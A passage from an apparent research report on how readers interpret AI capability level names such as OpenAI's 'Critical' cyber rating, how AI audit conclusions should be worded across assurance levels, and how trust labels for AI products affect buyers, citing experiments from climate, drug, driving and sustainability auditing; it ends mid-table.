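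Specialists made the same change. ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, put Astra at "the highest cybersecurity risk level, Critical". A year earlier, in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, the head of a security company responded to a warning about High capability, the lower level, as if it were about "'high' cybersecurity risks".

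The difference between a critical capability and a critical risk matters because OpenAI released Astra on the view that its capability was Critical but that safeguards had "sufficiently" minimized the risk of severe harm. A reader who has learned that Astra is a critical risk believes nearly the opposite about that risk. The reader may be right to doubt OpenAI's safeguards, but the Critical rating is not a reason to doubt them.

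Journalists had some reason to be confused about the levels. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, graded risk, and the company promised not to release models that still scored High or Critical after safeguards. This may be why Axios wrote in December 2025 that models at the Critical level "are unsafe to be released publicly". Nine months later, OpenAI broadly released a model at that level. Anyone who remembered the Axios explanation would have concluded that OpenAI had broken its own rule, but the rule had changed.

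Other reports left out the level or chose a more dramatic detail. Forlini's (2026) headline, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, went on to give "hacking concerns" as the reason, which is vague but probably more informative to a general reader than "Critical". In Constantin's headline, GPT-6.2 Astra beats the AISI test in five hours. That was its fastest run; the median was 15.4 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) did better by answering the question in its headline with "Yes, in a test setting" and listing the conditions in the first paragraph.

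These few examples suggest that coverage preserves a short explanation of a level better than the noun attached to it, though they are not a full count. ThaiCERT called the capability level a "risk level" but reproduced OpenAI's plain one-sentence explanation of Critical almost intact.

### Experiments on official words

There appear to be no published experiments on how people read the names of AI capability levels. The closest evidence comes from climate reports, drug approvals and cars.

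The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability phrases fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of meanings, and others saw a numerical range next to the phrase in the sentence.

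The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Many took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, even with the table available. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meanings. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. The numbers reduced the misreading everywhere but did not eliminate it.

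The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can designate a drug for a serious condition as a "breakthrough therapy" if early clinical evidence suggests it may be substantially better than existing treatments. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 597 people to read one of five descriptions of an imaginary lung cancer drug. Of those given only the facts, 11% judged the drug very or completely effective, compared with 25% of those whose description also included the word "breakthrough". The word "promising" had a similar effect, and a cautiously worded explanation of the designation weakened the effect.

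*What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a survey of 2,005 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems, all of which required the driver to supervise the car at all times. Each person heard two of the system names, without the car brands or any description. Of those who heard "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Autopilot drivers were in fact required to keep their hands on the wheel. The only system of the five designed for hands-free driving was Super Cruise.

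The trial by Krishnamurti and colleagues is the best evidence that a word alone can change a judgment, because it randomly assigned who saw the word and kept the drug the same. Teoh's result is weaker evidence because many respondents will have heard of Tesla's Autopilot before the call, and their answers reflect its reputation as well as its name.

### What carries over to AI levels

The effect most likely to carry over to AI levels is that readers interpret a word by its everyday meaning. "Critical", like "very likely" and "breakthrough", is an ordinary word with an official definition that most readers will never look up. The IPCC studies also suggest that publishing the definition in a separate table doesn't solve the problem. An AI level has no percentage to print beside its name. A short description in the same sentence might serve a similar purpose, though nobody has tested this.

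The direction and size of the effects carry over less well. Readers interpreted the IPCC's phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, but "Critical" has no equivalent midpoint. "Breakthrough" is praise, while "Critical" is a warning to most people, though a security team shopping for a powerful tool could read it as a recommendation. All three studies also used hypothetical situations, and a hospital choosing real software will usually ask more questions before deciding.

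Even experts can misunderstand a label if they don't know its definition. Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues (2016) surveyed 692 American physicians about the FDA's "breakthrough" designation. About half wrongly believed it required strong evidence, and more than nine in ten would choose a "breakthrough" drug over an otherwise similar one.

Even the people who write an official phrase may not agree on what it means. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the Central Intelligence Agency's forecasting office, wrote that his colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When he later asked what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

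Repeated use should help mainly when readers find out whether they were right. Someone who hears "70% chance of rain" every week can learn how often it rains after that forecast. Readers of AI capability levels get almost no such feedback, because the severe harms the levels concern are rare and good safeguards would prevent them. OpenAI staff are better able to learn the definition because they use it at work and see what follows from it. They will probably come to rely less on the everyday meaning of a level's name, but nearly everyone else will probably keep relying on it.

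Drivers get feedback from using their cars, but it doesn't always correct them. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems*, asked about 600 owners whether they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. 53% of Super Cruise users were, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Teoh's drivers, who were given only the names, showed the opposite order for Super Cruise and Autopilot, though the samples and questions were different. The owners' experience of what the car let them do may have mattered more than its name, but many still misunderstood what it could do.

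### The case for short names

Despite these problems, a scale without short names would be worse for most purposes. OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity is about 40 words long, and almost nobody will remember it. People can remember that Astra was the first model to reach the top level, which is true and useful even if they are unsure what the level involves.

Short names also help readers tell levels apart when the descriptions are similar. In December 2025 OpenAI described a High model as one that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. Its later description of Critical also involves unknown flaws and well-protected systems. The important differences are that a Critical model can attack many such systems and needs no one to guide each step. A busy official who read the two descriptions months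 apart could easily miss these differences, but would know at once from the names that Critical is above High.

Speed may be the best argument for naming levels. A company can attach duties to a name in advance, when nobody is under pressure, and then act as soon as the name might apply. OpenAI's August pause on Astra work followed this pattern, and many tasks were still on hold eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The precautions would have come later if OpenAI had first needed to agree on a careful description of what Astra could do.

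A fixed name also makes it easier to hold a developer to account. If the developer writes a new description for each model, it can choose words that avoid any earlier promise. With a named threshold, outsiders can at least ask whether a model has crossed it and whether the developer did what it said it would.

These are good reasons to have a name, but not to publish it alone. They don't favor adjectives over numbers, which can be just as memorable and can trigger the same duties.

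### One level, renamed

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity illustrates the drawbacks of each choice. Published sources either contain the misreadings of "Critical" below or warn against them. The other misreadings are guesses that someone would need to test on readers.

| Version | Example | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Cyber 2 | The scale goes up to 5 or 10, so this model is fairly harmless. Or the model is well defended against cyberattacks. |
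| Adjective | Critical | The released product is a critical risk. Or the model contains a critical software flaw. |
| Descriptive phrase | Autonomous attacks on hardened systems | The model attacks systems on its own initiative. Or any customer can get it to do so. |

The descriptive phrase is the closest of the three to the definition, though it may also be the most alarming. "Autonomous" is technically accurate because nobody directs each step, but many readers who aren't specialists will take it to mean that nobody asked for the attack.

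A label combining words and numbers would probably work better, such as "cyber capability 2 of 2, before safeguards". It shows the subject, the direction and the length of the scale, and "before safeguards" addresses the confusion between capability and risk in the coverage of Astra. OpenAI could follow the label with the plain sentence it already uses. Headline writers would still shorten the name, perhaps to "level 2", which is uninformative but doesn't suggest that the safeguards have failed.

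## Wording the auditor's conclusion

Besides naming a level, an audit report has to state the auditor's conclusion, usually in a sentence or two that is often the only part anyone quotes. Auditors who check companies' accounts and sustainability reports have two standard forms of conclusion, one for limited assurance and one for reasonable assurance. Researchers have tested both forms on readers, but there appear to be no such experiments on AI audits.

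For reasonable assurance, the auditor words the conclusion positively, giving an opinion that the company's information is fairly stated "in all material respects", meaning that it has no errors large enough to matter to a reader's decisions. American standards call the work behind this opinion an examination. Limited assurance involves a shorter check, called a review, and a negatively worded conclusion that nothing came to the auditor's attention that would make them believe there is a material error. American limited-assurance reports typically add that a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination" and that the auditor therefore does not express an opinion.

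The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for this work. Under its *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), auditors giving limited assurance respond to the risk of error in each disclosure as a whole, such as a company's reported water use. Auditors giving reasonable assurance respond to the risk in each assertion about it, such as that the figure is accurate and that it covers every factory.

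Brundage and colleagues also use the word "limited", for AAL-1, but they call AAL-2 "moderate" and AAL-3 "high". According to *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance* (Sheldon and Jenkins, 2020), American standards called their two levels "moderate" and "high" before renaming them "limited" and "reasonable". An accountant who remembers the old terms might therefore think that AAL-1 and AAL-2 are the same level.

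The sample conclusions for AI audits also change form, from negative at AAL-1 to positive at the three higher levels. The research on the two forms is therefore most relevant to the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2.

### Why the weaker form can sound stronger

An auditor can truthfully write the negative conclusion whenever they have found no problems, and the less carefully they look, the fewer they find. The wording is the same whether the check would have caught 10% or 90% of serious flaws, so readers need other information to judge how much to rely on the conclusion.

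The everyday meanings of the words probably add to the problem. "Nothing" in the weaker form sounds absolute, while the stronger form offers only "reasonable" assurance and an "opinion" that the information is correct in "material respects". Someone who doesn't know that reasonable assurance is the higher level could easily take "reasonable" to mean "fair" or "so-so".

*Can Customized Procedure Descriptions Communicate Information Credibility* (2018) points out that the IAASB considers practitioners unable to quantify how much assurance a limited engagement gives, yet presumes that readers can judge it from the auditor's description of the work. The standard allows any level from just above "inconsequential" to just below "high", so it is hard for a reader to work out the level from a list of procedures.

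### Investors who adjusted too little

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, compared 117 MBA students, who stood in for private investors, with 110 experienced auditors. Everyone read about an imaginary electronics manufacturer that had beaten its target for saving water, and then an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. They rated from 1 to 11 how confident they were that the water information was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The averages were:

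| Readers | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |

The students knew which level was higher, but the level affected their confidence only about half as much as it affected the auditors'. The effect was about 0.5 within-group standard deviations for students and 0.9 for auditors. The two groups nearly agreed under reasonable assurance. The expectation gap appeared under limited assurance, which is what most companies buy. Fewer than 10% of the large American companies that publish sustainability reports pay for reasonable assurance.

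The level of assurance had especially little effect on how accurate the students thought the report was. Among students whose imaginary company had written its report mainly for investors, the average accuracy rating was 7.03 with reasonable assurance and 7.00 with limited assurance. Among auditors given the same scenario, the average fell from 7.26 to 5.72. These subgroups had only about 30 people each, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

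The study has two weaknesses. The test for whether students adjusted less than auditors was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The auditors are also an imperfect benchmark, as Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge, because their ratings show what professionals believe, which could be wrong.

On the other hand, the experiment made the task easier than it is in real life. Participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue, and they received feedback on wrong answers. The students still put more confidence in limited assurance than the auditors did. Inattention can't easily explain this difference, and ordinary readers who skim the report could well do worse.

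The students also thought slightly better of managers who had chosen reasonable assurance, while the auditors did not. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.06), but buyers of AI systems might similarly treat an AAL-2 audit as a sign of good character as well as a more thorough check.

### Readers who saw no difference, or the reverse

In *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) showed 436 American private investors a company's results with either limited assurance (the weaker level) or reasonable assurance on the sustainability information. The assurance report was either separate from the report on the company's finances or combined with it. When the reports were separate, investors who saw limited assurance found the information more credible and the company a better investment than those who saw reasonable assurance. When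 the reports were combined, the level made no difference.

An earlier version of the study, *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* (Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues, 2017), suggests that participants mistakenly believed the limited assurance report conveyed more assurance than the reasonable assurance report. Participants also found combined reports harder to understand, which may be why the level of assurance had no effect in those reports.

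Sheldon and Jenkins found almost no difference in believability between the levels. They recruited 153 Americans online and showed them the greenhouse gas emissions of an imaginary drinks company. The figures were much better or much worse than the industry average, and came with limited assurance, reasonable assurance or none. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the report's believability at 1.77 with limited assurance, 1.80 with reasonable assurance and 1.77 with none.

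When the company's emissions were low, limited assurance scored highest, at 2.08, compared with 1.65 for reasonable assurance and 1.44 for no assurance. Only the difference between limited assurance and no assurance was statistically significant. A company with good news could therefore have bought the cheaper limited assurance without being believed less.

More worryingly, assurance also made companies with high emissions more attractive as investments. Participants rated such a company at −1.41 when it was unaudited, −0.27 with limited assurance and −0.57 with reasonable assurance, even though the auditor had only supported figures showing that it polluted far more than its rivals. Some participants may have reasoned that an honest polluter is a better investment than a dishonest one, but others may have just counted the audit in the company's favor. An AI developer whose auditor confirms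 that its safeguards are poor could get the same undeserved benefit.

Many readers also assume that someone has checked a report when nobody has. Of the 67 participants who saw no assurance report, 62 said the emissions figures had been verified to at least some extent. The question may have encouraged this, because it asked how far the figures had been verified and only one of the seven answers was "no verification". Even so, 52 chose at least a moderate level. If readers of AI companies' own safety reports make the same assumption, an honest AAL-1 statement could lower their confidence by revealing how little checking took place.

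Sheldon and Jenkins describe an experiment by Rivière-Giordano and colleagues (2018) in which financial analysts were less likely to recommend a company with a low level of assurance on its environmental information than one with no assurance at all. If people reacted the same way to AI audits, developers would have a reason to avoid them.

The article grew out of Sheldon's dissertation, *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (2016), so the two aren't independent evidence. Auditors sometimes give reasonable assurance on some figures and limited assurance on others, and the dissertation also tested these mixed reports. Private investors generally found a company's report as reliable with mixed assurance as with either level alone. An AI auditor might likewise examine a developer's security at AAL-2 and its biological safeguards at AAL-1.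 Readers probably won't keep track of which level goes with which claim unless the auditor writes a separate conclusion for each.

### Why the results conflict

Whether readers can tell assurance levels apart depends partly on what they already know. In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) gave readers a limited or reasonable assurance report, with or without sentences comparing the evidence and assurance at the two levels. Without these sentences, readers could not tell the levels apart. The rules at the time required the comparison only in limited-assurance reports, and when it appeared only there, only better-informed readers could distinguish the levels. When both reports included it, less-informed readers could too.

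Professionals also tend to rank the assurance levels correctly. In *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, Quick and Yalçin (2025) asked Turkish financial analysts to judge a fictional company from its anti-bribery report. The 116 analysts included in the results responded more favorably to reasonable assurance.

Seeing both levels also helps people tell them apart. In *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026), business students in Egypt read explanations of the two levels, then judged an imaginary renewable energy company with limited assurance and again with reasonable assurance. Half saw assurance from an audit firm, and the rest saw it from another kind of firm. In the audit firm group, students' agreement that they relied on the company's report rose from 6.32 with limited assurance to 7.48 with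 reasonable assurance, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Students' ratings rose from limited to reasonable assurance with both audit and non-audit firms, and the type of firm made no significant difference at either level. Students responded better to reasonable assurance from a non-audit firm than to limited assurance from an audit firm. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where many auditors will be research groups rather than accounting firms. But all the students saw limited assurance first, so some of the improvement may have come from reading about the company twice or from guessing what the experimenters expected.

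The same study excluded 39 of its 87 participants because they could not correctly identify the level they had seen, even though they had just read an explanation. For anyone writing for the public, that 45% failure rate may be more useful than the main result. Quick and Yalçin also excluded people who failed such a check. These exclusions make readers seem less confused than they are. Sheldon and Jenkins discarded many responses for other reasons but kept people who had misjudged the level, and they found no overall difference.

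| Study | Readers | Levels each reader saw | Level they rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | MBA students, corrected if they misread the level | One | Reasonable |
| Dilla and colleagues | American private investors | One | Limited in separate reports, neither in combined ones |
| Sheldon and Jenkins | Americans recruited online | One or none | Neither overall |
| Low and Boo | Better- and less-informed readers | One | Reasonable, if less-informed readers had the comparison in both reports |
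| Quick and Yalçin | Turkish financial analysts | One or none | Reasonable |
| 2026 Egyptian experiment | Business students given explanations | Both | Reasonable |

Readers with expertise or help mostly ranked the levels correctly, while those with neither often did not. The format of the report explains less of this difference, since Bhaskar and colleagues also used a separate report on the sustainability information and their students ranked the levels correctly.

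The remaining explanation is small differences in wording, which Dilla and colleagues blame for their reversed result. Sheldon and Jenkins describe an experiment by Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003) in which shareholders could distinguish a high-assurance report from three versions of a moderate-assurance report, but not from a fourth. Nobody has shown which words cause the reversal. Sheldon suspects the sentence in limited-assurance reports that mentions a higher level of assurance, but it isn't clear why readers would trust a company more after learning that it had chosen the lower one.

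Most readers of AI audits will have neither expertise nor help, so the less encouraging experiments are probably the better guide. AI auditing also has four levels for readers to confuse instead of two. But the effects may differ in size, since people might read "nothing came to our attention" more suspiciously when the subject is cyberattacks than when it is water use.

### Which remedies changed readers' judgments

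Sentences that contrast the levels have the best evidence, because Low and Boo showed that they help less-informed readers. Reports at every level need to include them. If only AAL-1 reports mention the rest of the scale, readers of an AAL-3 report can't tell that the check was unusually deep.

Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney (2020), in *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, tested versions of an assurance report on greenhouse gas emissions. A positive conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" each increased readers' confidence. Listing a procedure that is essential for reasonable assurance had no significant effect, and neither did explicitly saying that the auditor had left it out.

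The likely reason is that a reader who isn't an auditor can't tell which procedures matter. A hospital manager considering Lantern would have the same difficulty with a list of its auditor's tests. The result also means that an auditor could win more trust without doing more work, by wording the conclusion in the positive form. Standard setters for AI audits should therefore specify which levels may use that form.

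The third remedy is a plain statement of what the auditor did not do. The same experiment is the closest test of it, and the MBA students still differed from the auditors even though the limited-assurance report included the standard disclaimer. Such statements probably won't correct a general reader's first impression, but they are still worth including for specialists and for anyone who later needs to establish what the auditor promised.

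ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, commissioned Veronika Koller, a linguist at Lancaster University, to analyze eight long audit reports. She found pervasive hedging, along with statements about what the audit was not. This wording can make auditors look as if they are distancing themselves from their own conclusions. ICAEW suggests that auditors emphasize what they did and cut unnecessary statements about what they did not or could not do.

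That advice is sensible for company accounts, where readers know roughly what an audit covers. It suits AI audits less well because an AAL-1 audit has large gaps that few readers would guess. A long list of disclaimers would still be a mistake, so the auditor could pick the one or two gaps most likely to change a reader's decision and explain their implications.

Companies can also mark which parts of their reports an auditor has checked. *Too Good To Be True* (Baier, Göttsche and colleagues, 2021) found that the explicitness of these marks and the depth of the assurance together influenced how credible readers found a sustainability report. Readers could still misinterpret the marks, so a tick beside a developer's safety claim should at least point them to the auditor's conclusion about that claim.

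### What belongs in an AI audit report

Brundage and colleagues recommend six parts for the full report:

- The scope, including the types of risk assessed and the reasons for any exclusions.
- The assurance level.
- The overall conclusions and any reservations.
- The reasoning behind each conclusion. The auditor should also record the evidence, where possible in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps.
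- Recommendations for fixing any problems.
- Detailed documentation of the analysis and findings, as far as confidentiality and the integrity of the audit allow.

The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive all of this. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

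The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor should record the company's objections. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it (an adverse inference). The auditor shouldn't then write "we found no evidence" in the conclusion and mention the refusal only in the section on scope.

These recommendations barely cover how to word the conclusion. In their only example, the auditors agree with the company that "the risk posed by their models is currently low", which is a positive conclusion about the whole company. At AAL-1, auditors who wrote this would be claiming far more than their work could support, and going by Vera-Muñoz and colleagues, many readers would believe them.

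The public summary is also a weak point because the company writes it. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) asked members of the public to communicate probabilities, and academic researchers to communicate research findings to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made them 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They slanted their words more than their numbers, and this slant influenced their readers. An auditor asked to approve a company's summary should therefore check whether phrases such as "very few" have replaced figures in the original report.

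### Rewriting the AAL-1 conclusion

The sample AAL-1 conclusion, "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", is better than the standard negative form because it also gives the length of the audit and the kind of access the auditor had. Its weakest word is "reliably", which auditors could interpret differently. If the system succeeded in 4 of 60 attempts, one auditor might call that unreliable and publish the sentence unchanged, while another might find it alarming.

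The first version replaces the word with a count. The figures in all three versions are invented.

> In three weeks of testing through the developer's interface, we gave the system 60 cyberattack tasks that had no published solutions, and it completed none.

Thaler and colleagues provide the main support for this change, since numbers leave less room for slant. The count also lets a reader estimate how much the tests could have missed. If the tasks were a random sample of the attacks that matter, a system that could complete 5% of such attacks would still fail all 60 about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The auditor can therefore rule out a success rate much above 5%, but not one of 2%. As a rule of thumb, when every attempt fails, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 1,000 failures would lower it to 0.3%. Real attackers don't choose their methods at random, so the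 true limit is less certain than this calculation implies.

This version could leave a reader more reassured than before, although the auditor has done the same work. "It completed none of them" sounds firmer than "we found no evidence", and Vera-Muñoz and colleagues found that positive conclusions raise confidence. The second version therefore adds a contrast with the other levels and a description of one important gap.

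> In three weeks of testing through the developer's interface, we gave the system 60 cyberattack tasks with no published solution, and it completed none. This was an AAL-1 audit, the least thorough of four levels, and we relied heavily on what the company told us. An AAL-2 audit would take months and test more of those statements directly. We did not use specialist methods for bringing out hidden abilities, so a skilled attacker may get further than we did.

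Low and Boo's results support the contrast, provided that reports at the higher levels include one too. The last sentence has weaker support. Vera-Muñoz and colleagues found that naming a missing procedure made no significant difference, so the sentence also says what the gap means for the reader. That addition is a reasonable guess but needs testing. The version follows ICAEW's advice by leaving out the many other things the auditor did not do.

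The conclusion is about 80 words, which is too long for a headline or a sales page. The company or a journalist will shorten it, so the auditor should supply a short version first.

> In a basic three-week check, the system failed all 60 of our cyberattack tasks. A deeper check could still find that it is dangerous.

"Basic" replaces "AAL-1" here because newcomers can tell from it that better checks exist. Many of the investors in the study by Dilla and colleagues apparently couldn't tell that from "limited". The second sentence will seem obvious to a specialist, but it is there for readers like the MBA students, who understood that one check was weaker than the other but not how much weaker.

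## Designing a label for buyers and users

Many buyers will see a label next to the price, such as a seal, a letter or a colored light, but never read even the shortest version of an auditor's conclusion. The label's designer has to decide whether to show only a pass or several levels, and whether to give one overall grade or one for each property. The designer also has to consider products without a label, because buyers will draw conclusions about those too.

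Experiments on labels for AI products are closer to this subject than the experiments on auditors' wording. But the labels they tested graded how trustworthy or secure a product was, so participants were right to take a better mark as praise for the product, whereas it would be a mistake to read a higher AAL that way.

### Seals that show only a pass

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of a real seal, the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed around 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". The 302 participants were Swiss adults, representative of the country in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation. They rated each AI from 0 to 100, learned about the seal,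 then rated the same AI again as if it had the seal.

For high-stakes uses, average trust rose from 49 to 58 with the seal, and willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61. For low-stakes uses, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. What the AI was used for mattered more than the seal, since people trusted a certified AI for high-stakes decisions less than an uncertified one for low-stakes decisions. The study had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without seeing a seal, so some of the increase may come from people guessing what the researchers expected.

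The 12 interviews that came before the survey are more useful to a designer. Eleven interviewees said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same about "fair user interaction". Some worried that a seal without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". One wanted to know whether the AI was right 99% of the time or only 80%, which the seal did not cover.

The survey supports the same conclusion. About 81% of participants preferred an AI with the seal, but only 55% agreed that the seal addressed their concerns. So at least a quarter preferred an AI with the seal without agreeing that it addressed their concerns.

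*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals generally did not change trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification, but they had the most trouble understanding seals that stood for it.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper about software that invests people's money, describes the evidence on such labels as mixed. It cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used this software said certification and similar designations were very important in choosing a financial adviser. People readily say they value certificates, so such answers are weak evidence that a certificate changes their judgment. The paper also describes a proposed "trust tipping point", beyond which a label adds no trust because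 people already find the system trustworthy enough. The smaller gains for low-stakes uses in the Swiss survey fit that idea but don't prove it.

The largest effects come from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 128 people imagined applying to a company that screened applicants with an AI system called MyJob, and some saw a simple seal for trustworthy AI. On seven-point scales, the seal raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and willingness to use it by 1.10. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed seal that listed seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. The detailed seal raised trust in competence by about half a point more than the simple seal.

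These effect sizes are not very reliable. In the second experiment, the simple seal raised trust in MyJob's competence by 2.06 points, more than double the increase in the first, although the seal and the imaginary system were the same. Both experiments recruited participants through social media and direct messages. The third experiment is a better guide because its 846 participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Average trust in competence was 5.06 with the detailed seal and 4.27 without it. The effect was about the same whether the AI judged job applications or recommended songs, whereas Scharowski and colleagues found larger gains for high-stakes uses.

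Participants in the third experiment also read that a specialized foundation had awarded the seal after a panel of experts checked the system. Anyone who believed this already trusted the issuer, which may be why the effect was stronger than what Wischnewski and colleagues found. A designer with a new, unknown seal can probably expect the weaker effect.

A pass-only seal suits a requirement that a product either meets or fails, such as a hospital's rule that an outsider must have audited the system. It doesn't help a buyer choose between two products that both have the seal. Also, the companies most eager to get a seal don't always have the best products.

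### Labels with several levels

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested a label with three levels on 102 people. They rated two imaginary products, a smart fridge and a voice assistant, first with no further information and then with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Everyone saw both text labels and graphic ones that resembled a traffic light. As the level rose, trust increased and anxiety about the product fell. Participants then compared pairs of labels and said how much more they would pay for the product with the higher level, and the amount depended on which levels they were comparing.

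Text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than graphic labels, but participants would pay a larger premium for a higher level when the labels were graphic. Pfeuffer concludes that text is better for increasing trust, while graphics may appeal more to companies and are quicker to process. That advice makes sense only if the goal is more trust. Both formats carried the same information, so at least one produced the wrong amount of trust, and the experiment can't show which. It also didn't test a label that combined text and graphics.

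The second experiment was more like shopping. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria 16 pictures of fridges and voice assistants with invented brands. Half of the products had an advertising slogan. A quarter had no label, and the rest had a traffic-light label that graded the whole product against the same seven European requirements that de Almeida and colleagues used.

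Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product all rose from red to yellow to green. People would again pay more for a higher level, but they would pay the smallest premium for the step from red to yellow. The slogans had no effect on labeled or unlabeled products, so the experiment couldn't show whether labels protect people from advertising, which Pfeuffer had hoped to find out. The labels also didn't change what participants thought of the brands, but participants saw each brand with its label only once.

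Participants read a short description of each requirement, but Pfeuffer did not tell them how much a product had to do to earn each color, or how the seven requirements combined into one light. Pfeuffer left this out because objective thresholds for AI do not yet exist and because the results should not depend on a particular set. People still responded strongly to the colors. A company running a lenient scheme could therefore probably win as much trust with its green light as a company running a strict one, at least until buyers had used the products.

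The basic result is also less surprising than it sounds, because participants had just read that green meant high trustworthiness and they saw all three colors in one session. The experiments on auditors' reports suggest that people rank levels more easily when they see more than one, but a shopper who sees a single yellow light has nothing to compare it with.

People who generally trusted AI, or who rated their own knowledge of it highly, reacted more strongly than others to both good and bad levels. Labels may therefore do less for the buyers who need them most, those who know little about AI. Pfeuffer treats this finding cautiously because people who start with very low trust can't lower it much further.

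The main advantage of a label with several levels is that it can reduce trust as well as increase it. Participants rated products with a red light below products with no label. A pass-only seal never appears on a bad product, so it can't warn anyone directly.

Traffic-light colors would be a bad choice for an assurance level, however. Lantern's audit is at AAL-1, the lowest of four levels, so it would presumably get a red light, and buyers would think the product was dangerous when the light only meant that the check was shallow. An unaudited rival would have no light and would look safer. Plain words such as "basic outside check" avoid this problem.

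### Raising trust and calibrating it

All of these researchers showed that a label can change trust, but the change may be for the worse. Suppose one triage system ranks 95 of 100 patients correctly and another only 70, and nurses accept 80% of the rankings from each. Both systems then get a seal, and the nurses accept 90% from each, so they trust both systems more but still equally. If they can't tell which rankings are wrong, they now accept 27 of the weaker system's 30 mistakes, up from 24.

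A label that calibrated trust would have widened the gap between the two systems and ideally helped the nurses reject each system's wrong rankings. To test whether a label does this, researchers need a system whose accuracy they know.

The experiments so far used imaginary products. MyJob has no error rate, and Pfeuffer assigned the red, yellow and green lights at random. Pfeuffer concludes that labels help people calibrate their judgments, but the experiment measured only how trustworthy the products seemed. People can clearly follow a label, but this brings them closer to the truth only if the label is accurate.

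At least one experiment has come closer to a real test. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of that research, describes 644 people using an AI of varying reliability to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified system more (an average of 3.53, compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterward, trust depended mainly on the system's reliability, and certification had no direct effect. People were more disappointed by an unreliable system if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

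According to the same summary, certification also made people more likely to follow correct advice from an unreliable system. But calibration also requires rejecting wrong advice, which lower vigilance could make harder. The summary is second-hand, so its details may not be exact.

If the result holds, labels matter most where buyers and users can't correct them from experience. For example, a misleading label about a model's biological capability could go uncorrected for years.

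### One overall grade or one per property

An overall grade combines scores for different properties, so a strong score can hide a weak one. For example, an assessor might score two triage systems from 0 to 100 for security, privacy and accuracy. The first gets 90, 90 and 30, and the second gets 70 for each. Both average 70, but a hospital should not want the first, because it ranks patients poorly.

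Other ways of combining the same scores give different answers:

| Method | 90 / 90 / 30 | 70 / 70 / 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70 | 70 |
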